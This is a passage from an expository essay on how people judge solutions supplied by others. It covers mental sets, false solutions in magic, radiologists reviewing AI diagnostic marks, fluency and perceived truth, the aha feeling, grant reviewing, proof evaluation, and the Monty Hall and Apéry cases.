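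Some of the 18 may have got the answer right without understanding why. With five options, a few people will be right by luck, and others will have had a sound hunch but written a poor justification for it. Their rejection of the argument would then be fair, even though the answer was correct. This difficulty arises whenever false rejections are identified from the answers alone.

The exclusions are a more serious problem. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be those who had done well on the problems, so the rest may not have been paying much attention. Trouche and colleagues did find that 64% of the people who had answered the switched problem correctly noticed the change, compared with 41% of those who had answered it wrongly. The results therefore come from the less attentive half of the sample. People who remember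 their reasons might defend them better, or might be more stubborn.

A second experiment, with 174 participants, added an opening round in which people gave a quick, intuitive answer before they wrote any argument. This tested whether people did better at the end only because they were seeing the problems again. Before the final questions, the researchers also told half the participants that they would be paid whatever they said, in case some were hiding that they had noticed the switch. Of those who did not report noticing, 58% rejected their own argument, almost the same share as before.

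### False solutions that hide the true one

In the experiments described so far, people could accept or reject the answer they were given. A supplied answer can also affect what people can think of afterwards, even if they don't accept it.

Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *Magicians fix your mind*, used the false solution, a technique from stage magic in which the magician hints at a method that he isn't using. Participants watched a short trick in which a spectator chose one of six face-down cards, and it turned out to be the card that the magician had predicted. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Before the trick, the researchers exposed some participants to a false and unlikely explanation, that the magician could influence people's choices with his gestures. These participants were less likely to work out the real secret.

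In the water-jar experiments, Luchins's rule was familiar and had worked five times in a row. The idea about gestures was new to most participants and had never solved anything for them, yet it still interfered with a much simpler idea. Apparently, a first idea can block a second one without long practice.

In a follow-up, *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?*, Thomas, Didierjean and the psychologist Gustav Kuhn used a false solution that participants knew to be impossible, such as the magician hiding the card in his palm and slipping it into his back pocket. Exposure to this idea still made people less likely to discover the real method.

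These people had judged the supplied solution correctly, but it still impaired their search. Similarly, a referee who correctly rejects a broken proof may then be slower to think of a different proof that works. If the referee also has to say whether the theorem is likely to be true, the failed proof could make it seem less likely than it is.

Goldsmiths' *Magic trick study* quotes the researchers' explanation that people who have made the effort to construct a solution become stuck on it. This doesn't quite match the procedure, since the participants were given the false solution. Perhaps they had to work out how it would apply to the trick they were watching, which could take similar effort. A simpler possibility is that the suggestion gets people thinking about the magician's hands, so they never wonder about the cards. This would be a version of the attention account that Bilalić and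 colleagues proposed for chess.

Neither experiment asked people to judge the true solution. Someone who had missed it would be unlikely to reject it when shown it, because turning over the other five cards would show whether it was correct.

A wrong suggestion can sometimes help. Meyer and Frederick also ran a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle that asked people to consider 10, the wrong answer. According to Meyer, the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 19%. Most people would have thought of 10 anyway, and the odd request may have made a few of them suspicious. In contrast, people probably wouldn't have thought of the false explanation of the card trick on their own. A supplied answer may therefore harm a search most when it gives the person a new idea.

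### Answering before or after seeing an answer

If a first idea tends to block a later one, it should matter whether judges form their own answer before or after seeing the supplied one. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied this order in *Who Goes First?*, with professionals doing their usual work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded whether any of 33 possible findings was present in each. An AI model marked the findings it predicted were present. Eleven radiologists saw these marks together with the X-ray. The other eight entered their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the marks.

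An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The AI model was right on 94% of the findings, the radiologists who saw its marks at once were right on 91%, and those who answered first were right on 90%.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing what the model had marked. Even when they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time.

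Some of this persistence was justified, but probably not all of it. After the revisions, these radiologists still differed from the model on 11% of the findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The model was four points more accurate, so it was right in about 7.5 of those 11 points, or roughly two-thirds of the disagreements, and the radiologists were right in the other 3.5. This is only an estimate, because the percentages are rounded and the reference answers are uncertain, since radiologists often disagree on these X-rays. Still, a judge who knew those odds would have changed more than one diagnosis in twenty.

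As expected, the radiologists in the other group agreed with the model more often. When it marked a finding, they reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. When it marked nothing, the groups hardly differed.

The model marked a finding only if its confidence was at least 60%, so the effect of the mark can be isolated. An X-ray finding at 61% should look much like one at 59%, but only the first carries a red triangle. At that threshold, the chance of reporting a finding rose by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the marks from the start, and by 11 among those who answered before seeing them. The second group had settled nearly all its answers before any marks appeared, so most of its 11-point rise must come from the X-rays or from chance. The mark's own influence is probably closer to the difference, about 13 points.

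The effect was larger for less urgent findings. Among findings that call for immediate care, the group that saw the marks at once reported 67% of the marked findings and the other group 65%. Among less urgent ones, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the diagnoses that matter most. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is suggestive at best.

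Fogliato and colleagues' data can be used to examine whether seeing the model's answer first made the radiologists worse at judging it or only more willing to agree with it. For the findings on which radiologists disagree least, the paper reports accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. If a diagnosis that matches the model's counts as accepting its answer, these figures give the rates of accepting right and wrong answers, which signal detection theory uses to separate the two effects.

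| When the radiologists saw the model's answer | Matched it when it was right | Matched it when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the X-ray | 96% | 38% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| After answering | 94% | 34% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

Sensitivity is nearly the same in the two groups. Those who saw the model's answer from the start appeared more lenient, but with only 19 participants, the difference in c is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. A match with the model's answer also doesn't always mean acceptance, because a radiologist can reach the same answer independently. Still, the pattern resembles the average result for belief bias, which was also a shift in leniency.

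Earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results on the effect of answering before seeing AI advice. Fogliato and colleagues mention one by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people who answered first relied less on wrong AI advice, and one by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which answering first slightly improved predictions. Some of Fogliato's earlier work found no difference.

The radiologists' behavior is some evidence against a purely attentional explanation of why people reject supplied answers. On that explanation, pointing to the better answer should be enough to change people's minds. The model marked specific findings, and the radiologists who had already answered could look at each one again, but they seldom changed their minds. When they disagreed with the model, they were also less likely than the other group to say they would want a colleague's opinion, as if they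 considered the question settled.

This result also has an innocent explanation. The radiologists had already answered yes or no on all 33 findings, so they may have looked carefully at the disputed spot and learned nothing new from the model, which supplied a verdict and a confidence score but no argument. Unlike a slip reading "23 − 3", which a judge can check, a red triangle shows only that another party disagrees. Mercier and Sperber would expect people to be open to persuasion when given an argument and stubborn when given only a contrary verdict.

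A mental set could still affect judges through their first answer, because the familiar method produces that answer and people then hold on to it. If so, a set should do more harm to judges who solve the problem before reading the supplied solution than to judges who read it first. Fogliato and colleagues' data can't be used to test this, because their design doesn't separate the X-rays on which a radiologist's habits mislead from those on which they help.

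## Ease of processing as a cue to correctness

Judges who don't check every step of a solution may rely on how easy it was to follow. Psychologists call this processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising what is on the page, from conceptual fluency, the ease of understanding its meaning. Something can also be easy to process in itself (absolute fluency) or by comparison (relative fluency).

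Habitual use of a method could distort judgement through fluency. A judge who has used a method many times finds it easier to follow, and takes this ease as a sign that the solution is correct. A correct solution by an unfamiliar method is harder to follow, so it seems less convincing. On this account, the distortion can occur even when the judge has no rival answer in mind and is looking in the right place.

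The second step has by far the most evidence, and the third has a little. None of the experiments below tested the first step, because none varied how much practice people had with a method. The first step is plausible, since Luchins's participants became quick at B − A − 2C within five problems. But people who are quick at using a rule may not find somebody else's use of it easy to read.

### Statements that are easy to read

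Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported the best-known experiment on legibility and truth in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white computer screen. Sixteen named well-known cities. The other sixteen named obscure ones, and half of those were false. Some statements appeared in colours that stand out against white, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. Students more often judged statements to be true when they appeared in the clearer colours.

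According to a summary in *Processing of veracity cues*, the students judged hard-to-read statements true at about the chance rate and easy-to-read ones true more often, whether or not the statements were true. (The summary describes the colours as black and yellow, which doesn't match the original abstract.) The clear print therefore made the students more willing to say "true", a shift in response bias, but did not help them tell true from false.

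The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, which would raise the share of a bell curve above its original midpoint from 50% to about 55%. Repetition has a larger effect. People tend to think a claim truer if they have met it before, and *Is it all about the feeling?* reports more than 50 replications of this "truth effect" since it was first demonstrated in 1977. A meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues put its size at 0.49 standard deviations, which would raise the same share from 50% to 69%.

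Repetition is the better analogy for a mental set, since the judge has met a familiar method many times. The analogy is imperfect because people in the truth-effect experiments met the same statement again, whereas a referee who knows a method well is usually reading a new solution that uses it. Some psychologists doubt that ease explains the truth effect, and suggest that a repeated claim seems truer because it fits into a more coherent set of links in memory. A familiar method would have that advantage as well as being easy to read, so the effect on the judge would be much the same under either explanation.

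A more serious difference is that the students could do little to check the statements. Someone who has never heard of a city cannot work out which country it is in, and so has reason to use even a weak cue such as legibility, whereas a judge with a solution on the page can test it. The legibility effect in these experiments is therefore probably an upper limit for the effect on a judge who can and does check the solution.

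### People learn what ease means

Relying on ease is reasonable if easy statements are usually true. Christian Unkelbach tested this idea in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007). He first reproduced the usual effect by varying fluency directly. In a second experiment, he reversed the effect by adding a learning phase that changed the relationship between fluency and truth. In a third, people who had learned to associate clear colour contrast with falsehood applied that association to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. This transfer would be hard to explain unless colour contrast and repetition produced a similar feeling.

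Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained people to associate ease of processing with falsehood. They found that the usual tendency to take ease as a sign of truth was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. If this carries over to solution methods, feedback would be slow to stop a judge from trusting a familiar method.

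Unkelbach's account also predicts when the cue will mislead. A teacher may have learned over the years that students who understand a problem write clearer solutions than students who don't. Ease of processing is then evidence of correctness. It stops being evidence if the wrong solutions are as well laid out and smoothly worded as the right ones, which could happen if one AI model wrote them all. The teacher would keep trusting clear writing until they had received enough feedback to learn that it no longer indicated correctness.

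Other information can keep people from using ease of processing as a cue. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people learned whether each statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Some statements came with a picture that gave no evidence for them but presumably made them easier to process. The pictures made no difference, and people relied entirely on the source. The researchers suspected that this was because a picture is a weak way to make a statement feel easy, since earlier work had found that repetition and advice about a statement both affected its perceived truth. Still, a judge who knows that a solution comes from a respected colleague, or from a program that has beaten grandmasters, may pay less attention to how easily the solution reads.

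### Sums and solutions

Two lines of work come closer to judging a solution. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, started from anecdotes about mathematicians who treat beauty as a sign of truth. In two experiments, people had to decide quickly whether additions shown as dot patterns were correct. Some of the patterns were symmetrical, which did not affect whether the sum was right. People accepted the symmetrical additions more often, whether or not they were correct.

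People accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect sums when the dots were symmetrical, as one would expect if they took the pattern's tidy look as a sign of correctness. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, they would have accepted more of the correct sums but fewer of the incorrect ones. In the terms of the first section, H and F both went up, so the judges became more lenient.

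The researchers asked for fast decisions, so the finding applies to people who judge an answer at a glance. Symmetry is also a property of the pattern rather than the method, and all participants used the same method, addition.

Topolinski and Reber varied ease without changing the solution. They gave people a problem, such as an anagram or a mathematics problem, and then showed a proposed solution after a shorter or longer wait. People judged the solutions that came sooner to be truer. The length of the wait has no bearing on whether an anagram has been solved correctly, so this is a clear case of something irrelevant affecting how people judge a supplied solution.

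Appearance can also affect how accurately people judge. *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (Landy and Goldstone, 2007) reports four experiments in which people judged whether algebraic equations were valid, a task that depended on applying the order of operations correctly. The visual layout either supported or worked against the mathematical grouping. For example, the spacing in 2+3 × 4 wrongly suggests adding before multiplying. People were most accurate when the layout agreed with the mathematics, and the advantage was larger when the correct verdict depended on which operation came first.

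A bad layout made people misread the equation, so they became worse at telling valid equations from invalid ones. This error resembles the misreading of the bat-and-ball puzzle more than the error with the dots, where people trusted something because it looked neat. A solution in unfamiliar notation might lead to either kind of error.

### The feeling of insight

People sometimes feel strongly that an answer is right the moment it appears. *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience*, by Topolinski and Reber, lists four features of insight: it comes suddenly, the solution is easy to process, the experience is pleasant, and the person feels sure of being right. They propose that a solution's sudden appearance makes the problem surprisingly easy to process, and that this gain in ease, or fluency, produces both the pleasure and the confidence.

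On that account, it should not matter much whether people find a solution themselves or someone else supplies it. Two Russian studies allow a comparison. In *How Difficult Was It?*, Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues (2022) gave 120 people fifty puzzles each, with a minute per puzzle to find a word that goes with three others. For "chocolate", "truth" and "sorry", the answer is "bitter", which forms a set phrase with each in Russian. After a wrong answer or none, people saw the correct one. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024) gave 160 people rebuses, which are picture-like word puzzles, with 25 seconds for each. One rebus prints the word "knowledge" with a space in the middle, and the answer is the Russian expression for a gap in one's knowledge.

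| Solution | Word puzzles: share with a feeling of insight | Rebuses: average strength, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Own, correct | 56% | 3.67 |
| Own, wrong | 16% | 2.66 |
| Correct solution shown after a wrong answer | 63% | 4.59 |
| Correct solution shown after no answer | 59% | 4.47 |

Supplied solutions evidently produce an aha feeling about as often as solutions that people find themselves. The difference was not statistically significant for the word puzzles. For the rebuses, supplied solutions produced stronger feelings, but they were answers to puzzles that the person had just failed, which were harder on average. The researchers had also told people in advance that a supplied answer could cause an aha, which may have encouraged them to report one.

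*"Aha!" is stronger when preceded by a "huh?"* (2019) supports the idea that a change in ease is what counts. As its title indicates, the feeling is stronger after puzzlement, and seeing the solution changes people's ratings differently depending on whether their own answer was right. If that idea is right, fluency could sometimes favour an unfamiliar method. Someone who has been stuck on a problem may be more impressed by a strange but simple solution than by a routine one. The slip reading "23 − 3" might well have that effect on somebody who had just declared the last jar problem impossible. The third step of the proposed route therefore holds only when the unfamiliar solution stays hard to follow.

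It is less clear whether a judge can tell from the feeling that a supplied solution is correct. The Russian researchers supplied only correct solutions, so there is no rate for wrong ones to compare with the 59% and 63%. They also did not ask whether the supplied answer was plausible.

For people's own answers, the feeling does track correctness. Treating a reported aha as a verdict of "correct" gives

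d′ = z(0.56) − z(0.16) = 0.15 − (−0.99) = 1.15

This is a moderately useful signal. Of the answers people gave to the word puzzles, about 68% were right. From the table, the share was about 88% among answers with an aha and 52% among those without. But people were also asked directly whether they were confident, and they said yes for 87% of their correct answers and 15% of their wrong ones:

d′ = z(0.87) − z(0.15) = 1.13 − (−1.04) = 2.16

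Confidence was a much better guide to correctness than the feeling of insight. Moroshkina and colleagues also note that some people typed in an answer they did not believe just before time ran out. Such answers are usually wrong and rarely feel like insights, so counting them may make the feeling look more accurate than it is for answers that people seriously consider.

Correct solutions tend to get higher Aha! ratings than incorrect ones, but the feeling often misleads. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* describes the link with correctness as a general finding. In *What about False Insights?*, correct solutions had an average rating of 66.5 and incorrect ones 52.3, but 417 of the 1,124 incorrect solutions (37%) were rated above the average for correct ones. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) found that people's certainty predicted the feeling better than their accuracy did, as one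 would expect if the feeling is a form of confidence and not a separate source of evidence.

In the rebus study, people checked their own solutions against the correct ones and accepted 269 wrong answers as correct. These answers had an average aha score of 3.29, compared with 2.44 for wrong answers that people admitted were wrong. Moroshkina and colleagues say that in these cases people refused to accept their error. Some of the answers may instead have been near misses, with the right idea but the wrong wording. Such answers would feel more like insights and would also be easier to mistake for the correct one.

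### Insight that has nothing to do with the claim

If people take the feeling of insight as a sign of truth, it might make a claim that did not cause it seem true. Laukkonen (2020) tested this with 300 people who judged statements that came with anagrams. They gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagrams they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was largest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an aha moment.

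That is several times the size of the colour effect, but the two numbers are not comparable because experimenters can assign a statement's colour but cannot assign an aha experience. Whatever gave a person an aha when solving an anagram may also have made the statement more believable to them.

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* used broader claims and added a version with a delay. Without the delay, claims with solved anagrams had an average truth rating of 7.27 and claims with unsolved ones 6.67, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. With the delay, the ratings were 6.00 and 6.11. The delay significantly changed the effect of solving the anagram, and changed the effect of having an aha more clearly. So a feeling of insight seems to affect mainly how people judge what they are considering at that moment. A referee who puts a proof aside for a day may lose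 this bias without checking the proof any further.

### Telling ease apart from a mental set

A judge who trusts solutions that are easy to read and a judge with a mental set can reach the same verdicts, since both tend to favour the familiar method. Their errors should still differ in a few ways that an experiment could detect.

| Change in the experiment | If the judge relies on ease | If a mental set directs the judge's checking |
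|---|---|---|
| A familiar method replaces an unfamiliar one | The judge accepts more solutions, right and wrong alike | The judge misses more flaws of the kind the habit hides |
| The judge has more time | The effect shrinks as checking replaces impression | The effect lasts if the judge keeps checking the same places |
| The print or layout gets worse, with the same method | The judge accepts fewer solutions, right and wrong alike | Little changes |

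Reliance on ease and a mental set could each lead someone to accept a familiar but wrong solution, so false acceptances alone cannot distinguish them. Reliance on ease should shift the criterion c, as it seems to have done with the dots, whereas a set that works through attention, as the chess researchers proposed, should lower d′.

The prediction about time failed a partial test. Researchers expected people under time pressure to rely more on repetition when judging statements, but time pressure had no such effect, whether the statements were easy or difficult. The result for easy statements is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because most people could compare those statements with what they knew. Extra seconds would not have helped anybody judge the difficult ones, though they do help with a sum. A better test would repeat the dot experiment and give one group long enough to count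 the dots. If symmetrical sums still had an advantage, people would be using ease as more than a substitute for a missing check.

The available effect sizes suggest that legibility alone cannot distort judgements of correctness much. A judge with a sensitivity of 1.9 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would accept 83% of correct solutions and 17% of wrong ones. If easier reading made every solution seem sounder by 0.13 standard deviations, the size of the colour effect, she would accept 86% of the correct ones and 21% of the wrong ones. With a shift of 0.49, the size of the repetition effect, she would accept 93% and 32%. These numbers assume that effects on the perceived truth of statements carry over directly to solutions, which is doubtful. The hypothetical judge in the first section was stricter on unfamiliar solutions by more than one standard deviation. The ease produced in these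 experiments would account for at most half of that, so such a judge would probably have some other reason as well.

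## Experts judging unfamiliar work: field studies and documented cases

Puzzles have known answers, so an experimenter can count how often people reject correct solutions. Judgments of real work can seldom be checked this way. When a referee turns down a research proposal, usually nobody finds out whether the project would have succeeded. In field studies, experts judge real work, but most of these studies can show only that experts score unfamiliar work differently, not that they score it wrongly.

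### Scientists scoring research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school received 150 short proposals, about six pages each, for research on hormone-related disease. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, some from that field and some from outside it, and gave each one 15 proposals chosen at random. The scientists scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought. Because the proposals were assigned at random, their quality can't explain any difference between the scores of specialists and outsiders.

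The researchers measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own work by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. The keywords came from the standard list that librarians use to index medical papers. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical research. A proposal with twelve keywords, for example, has 66 pairs.

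Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The closest evaluators scored proposals 0.9 to 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, depending on the statistical model, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more flaws. If familiarity made work seem sounder, as experiments on processing fluency might suggest, specialists should have given the highest scores. But the keywords mix topics with methods, so an evaluator could know a disease well and still find the proposed technique unfamiliar.

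Specialists aren't always harsher on work near their own. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Li of committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which favoured proposals that cited their members. The committees' decisions on those proposals also agreed better with a later measure of quality based on citations. In signal detection terms, they were both more lenient towards work near their own and better at judging it. The committees knew who the applicants were and discussed them as a group, which may explain why they weren't harsher.

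The result on novelty looks more like the effect of a mental set, because highly novel proposals got lower scores. On the fitted line, the most novel proposal scores 2.7 points below the least novel one, but the line is a poor summary because scores rose with novelty at first and fell only for roughly the most novel fifth of proposals.

That estimate is less secure than the one for closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It uses 689 scores of proposals from inside the school, at about 14 scores per proposal, so it covers around 49 proposals, of which perhaps ten were highly novel. The researchers adjusted for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features. They report that these adjustments explain almost as much of the variation as treating each proposal separately would, and conclude that they left out little of importance. But with so few proposals, a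 long list of adjustments would explain a lot of the variation even if they had missed something important.

If the penalty for novelty is real, it could be a mistake, with experts misreading ideas that their knowledge doesn't cover, which is the explanation the researchers prefer. It could also be a sound judgement if very novel projects fail more often, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their evidence against it is that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, although novel projects should have more variable results. But judges can agree on a project's value even when its outcome is very uncertain.

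The data also give little support to the idea that specialised habits cause the penalty for novelty. Habits formed by years in one field should affect that field's specialists most, but the penalty did not vary detectably with the distance between the evaluator's expertise and the proposal.

### Forecasting which ideas will succeed

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how much audiences would like new circus acts, then compared the predictions with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. Some of the professionals were creators, who develop acts, and others were managers, who choose among them.

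Circus creators overestimated how well their own acts would do, but they predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did. According to CU Management, much of their advantage came from recognising the value of unconventional acts. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn't your boss* reports that the managers did no better than people with no circus background.

These managers were making predictions with no money at stake, so avoiding an expensive failure is a weaker explanation for their judgments than it is in the grant competition. Still, a manager who has watched many odd acts fail could reasonably expect the next one to fail too. The managers and creators were also different people with different careers. Berg also ran a laboratory experiment, and he attributes the creators' advantage to their role, which requires them to come up with ideas as well as assess them.

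Producing ideas can help a judge, even though the radiologists who diagnosed an X-ray before seeing the AI model's marks seldom changed their minds afterwards. The radiologists had already committed themselves to an answer to the question they were judging. Berg's creators had done so only when they judged their own acts, which they judged poorly.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* quotes Berg's conclusion that people's forecasts of new ideas are likely to get worse, or at best stay the same, as they learn more about their field. In the chess experiments, by contrast, greater skill was the best protection against a mental set. The difference may arise because a chess master can calculate whether a strange move works, while a circus expert cannot calculate what an audience will enjoy. Berg's results also concern popularity rather than correctness,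 since audiences can be wrong about quality.

### Whether a proof is valid

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid even though all the evidence is on the page. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Twenty-nine said yes and 80 said no.

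The argument concerned a familiar result, that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating a power of x,

∫ xⁿ dx = xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) + c

breaks down at n = −1, because it would divide by zero. A well-known way round this is to choose the constant so that the right-hand side becomes (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1), and then let n approach −1. For x = 2 and n = −0.99 the expression is 0.696, already close to ln 2, which is 0.693. The weak point is that the argument integrates first and takes the limit afterwards, when the theorem requires the opposite order. The two orders give the same answer here, but in general they need not, and a strict reader will want to know why they do.

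Whether the missing justification makes the proof invalid depends on how much a proof may leave to its reader. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, point out that every printed proof has gaps, so the 29 may have meant that they could complete this one themselves. They also suggest that hasty readers might accept a proof because they already believe its conclusion. Most of the group, however, rejected the argument even though they all knew its conclusion was true.

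Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians. This could equally reflect a habit of method or different standards for different work. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict after the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Under Mercier's theory, a good argument should have persuaded more of them, but perhaps many had already noticed the disputed step and thought it acceptable. Since there is no agreed right answer, nobody can say which group made the errors, and calculating a sensitivity makes no sense.

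Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They largely agreed about the typical ones but divided over one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about these unusual cases. Someone with a mental set usually doesn't know that there is anything to disagree about, so this looks more like an open dispute over conventions than a mental set.

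A finding by Martin and Harel, which Weber (2008) describes, fits much better with the idea that familiar form distorts judgment. Trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout and rejected valid ones in unfamiliar paragraph form. However, they were beginners, and they were responding to the layout rather than the method.

### Marking a correct answer reached by another route

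Teachers often have to decide how many marks to give a correct solution they did not expect. For example, a pupil can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle with an equation, or without algebra by subtracting the $1 difference from the total and splitting the remaining 10 cents equally between the two items, which makes the ball 5 cents.

Van Dooren, Verschaffel and Onghena (2002), in *The Impact of Preservice Teachers' Content Knowledge on Their Evaluation*, compared how trainee teachers in Flanders solved word problems with how they marked pupils' solutions. Future secondary teachers clearly preferred algebra in their own work and in their marking, even where arithmetic was the more obvious method. Trainees for primary schools adapted their marks better to the problem, although some used only arithmetic in their own work and failed on the harder problems.

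Of the field studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether a person's own method affects how they judge someone else's. But a lower mark for arithmetic is not a false rejection, because the marker may accept that the answer is right and think the method less valuable. Secondary teachers have reasons to prefer algebra, since they are supposed to teach it and it works on problems where arithmetic becomes unmanageable. Those reasons are weaker when a pupil has solved a simple problem in the simplest way. A better test of this effect would be to ask the same teachers which solutions were correct, and then which ones they would encourage in a class that had not yet begun algebra.

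Marks also vary a good deal when a solution uses no unusual method. *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* reports interviews with four mathematicians, whose scores for the same student proofs differed widely. Any effect of unfamiliarity has to be distinguished from this ordinary variation.

### The letters about Monty Hall

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's puzzle. In the puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant, whom record books had listed as having the world's highest IQ, said the contestant should switch, because the first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the remaining door has a 2/3 chance.

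She was right, provided the host always opens a door with a goat. In 300 games, the contestant's first choice hides the car about 100 times, and staying wins those games. In the other 200 or so, the host has only one goat he can reveal, so the car is behind the door he leaves closed, and switching wins.

Marilyn vos Savant received more than 10,000 letters, according to Priceonomics, and Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem* says that over 1,000 people with PhDs wrote to say she was wrong. Scott Smith of the University of Florida told her that after the host shows a goat "you now have a one-in-two chance of being correct". She explained the answer again in three more columns, but according to Today I Found Out's *The Story Behind the Most Heated, Controversial, and Downright Toxic Debate*, most of her correspondents still disagreed.

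Her critics could reasonably have objected that the puzzle as printed doesn't say that the host must open a door, and the odds depend on when he does. The Straight Dope, a newspaper column whose author admitted that he had jumped to a conclusion himself, gives the example of a host who always opens a door when the contestant has picked the car, but only half the time when the contestant has not. In 300 games, he would open a door 100 times with the car behind the first choice and 100 times with it behind the other closed door, so the odds would be even. Smith instead argued in the letter that two closed doors must mean equal chances.

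People learn from coins and dice to treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely, and this method usually works. Applying it here looks like a mental set in the broad sense, and is probably the clearest example among the four cases. The method also quickly gives a plausible answer, which people then fixate on, like those who say that the ball costs 10 cents.

Some of the letters were sexist, and a magazine columnist has less authority in mathematics than a professor, but neither can be the main reason readers rejected the answer. In *The 3-Door Monty Hall Problem*, Shermer describes how his own readers rejected it years later, after he had explained it in *Scientific American*. He had never received so many letters about a column. The puzzle's novelty can't be the cause either, because Martin Gardner had published a version in 1959.

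Argument alone did not persuade some very able people. The mathematician Paul Erdős refused to accept the answer to the Monty Hall problem when his friend Andrew Vázsonyi explained it to him, and gave in only after Vázsonyi ran a computer simulation. The simulation may have persuaded him because he could see how often switching won without first giving up his own way of counting. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University who had asked vos Savant to confess her error, later wrote to her again to admit that he had been wrong.

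### Apéry's lecture on ζ(3)

In June 1978 Roger Apéry, a 61-year-old professor at Caen, told a conference near Marseille that he had proved a certain number irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. The number, ζ(3), is the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes:

1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + … = 1.2020569…

Leonhard Euler had found exact formulas in the eighteenth century for the same sum with even powers, such as squares and fourth powers, but little was known about the odd powers.

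Apéry's idea was to approximate ζ(3) by fractions that are too good. If a number equals p/q, then any other fraction a/b must differ from it by at least 1/(qb). So a sequence of different fractions that gets close much faster than its denominators grow can only be approaching an irrational number. Apéry found his fractions with this rule:

(n + 1)³uₙ₊₁ = (34n³ + 51n² + 27n + 5)uₙ − n³uₙ₋₁

Starting from 1 and 5, the rule produces 73 and then 1445. Starting from 0 and 6, it produces 351/4. Dividing the second sequence by the first gives 6/5, then 351/292, which is correct to five decimal places. In the long run, the denominators grow by a factor of at most about 682 at each step, while the error shrinks by a factor of about 1,154. Because the error shrinks faster than the denominators grow, ζ(3) is irrational.

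Listeners had good reason to be suspicious. The rule divides by (n + 1)³ at every step, so the first sequence would be expected to fill up with fractions, but Apéry claimed that it contains only whole numbers. He also needed both sequences to obey the same rule, and gave only an outline of the argument. Van der Poorten (2004), in *A Proof that Euler Missed*, recalls that the lecture turned people's scepticism into "rank disbelief". Casual listeners, and those who didn't know French, seemed to hear only a series of unlikely claims.

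A few listeners checked the claims. Henri Cohen, with help from Don Zagier, soon filled in the missing steps, and by October Frits Beukers had found a shorter proof. Apéry's own argument was sound. In *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)*, Mahboubi and colleagues (2019) used a computer to check a complete version that largely follows it, and they describe the common rule as the crux of the proof.

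Unfamiliar methods probably had little to do with the disbelief. The steps are mostly elementary, as van der Poorten's title implies. The audience heard an incomplete, badly explained proof of a result that had resisted everyone since Euler, and doubt was the right response. Some listeners went wrong by concluding that his claims were false because he hadn't proved them. They could have tested some of the claims that evening by working out the next few terms with a calculator and seeing that they were whole numbers.

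### Heegner's neglected proof

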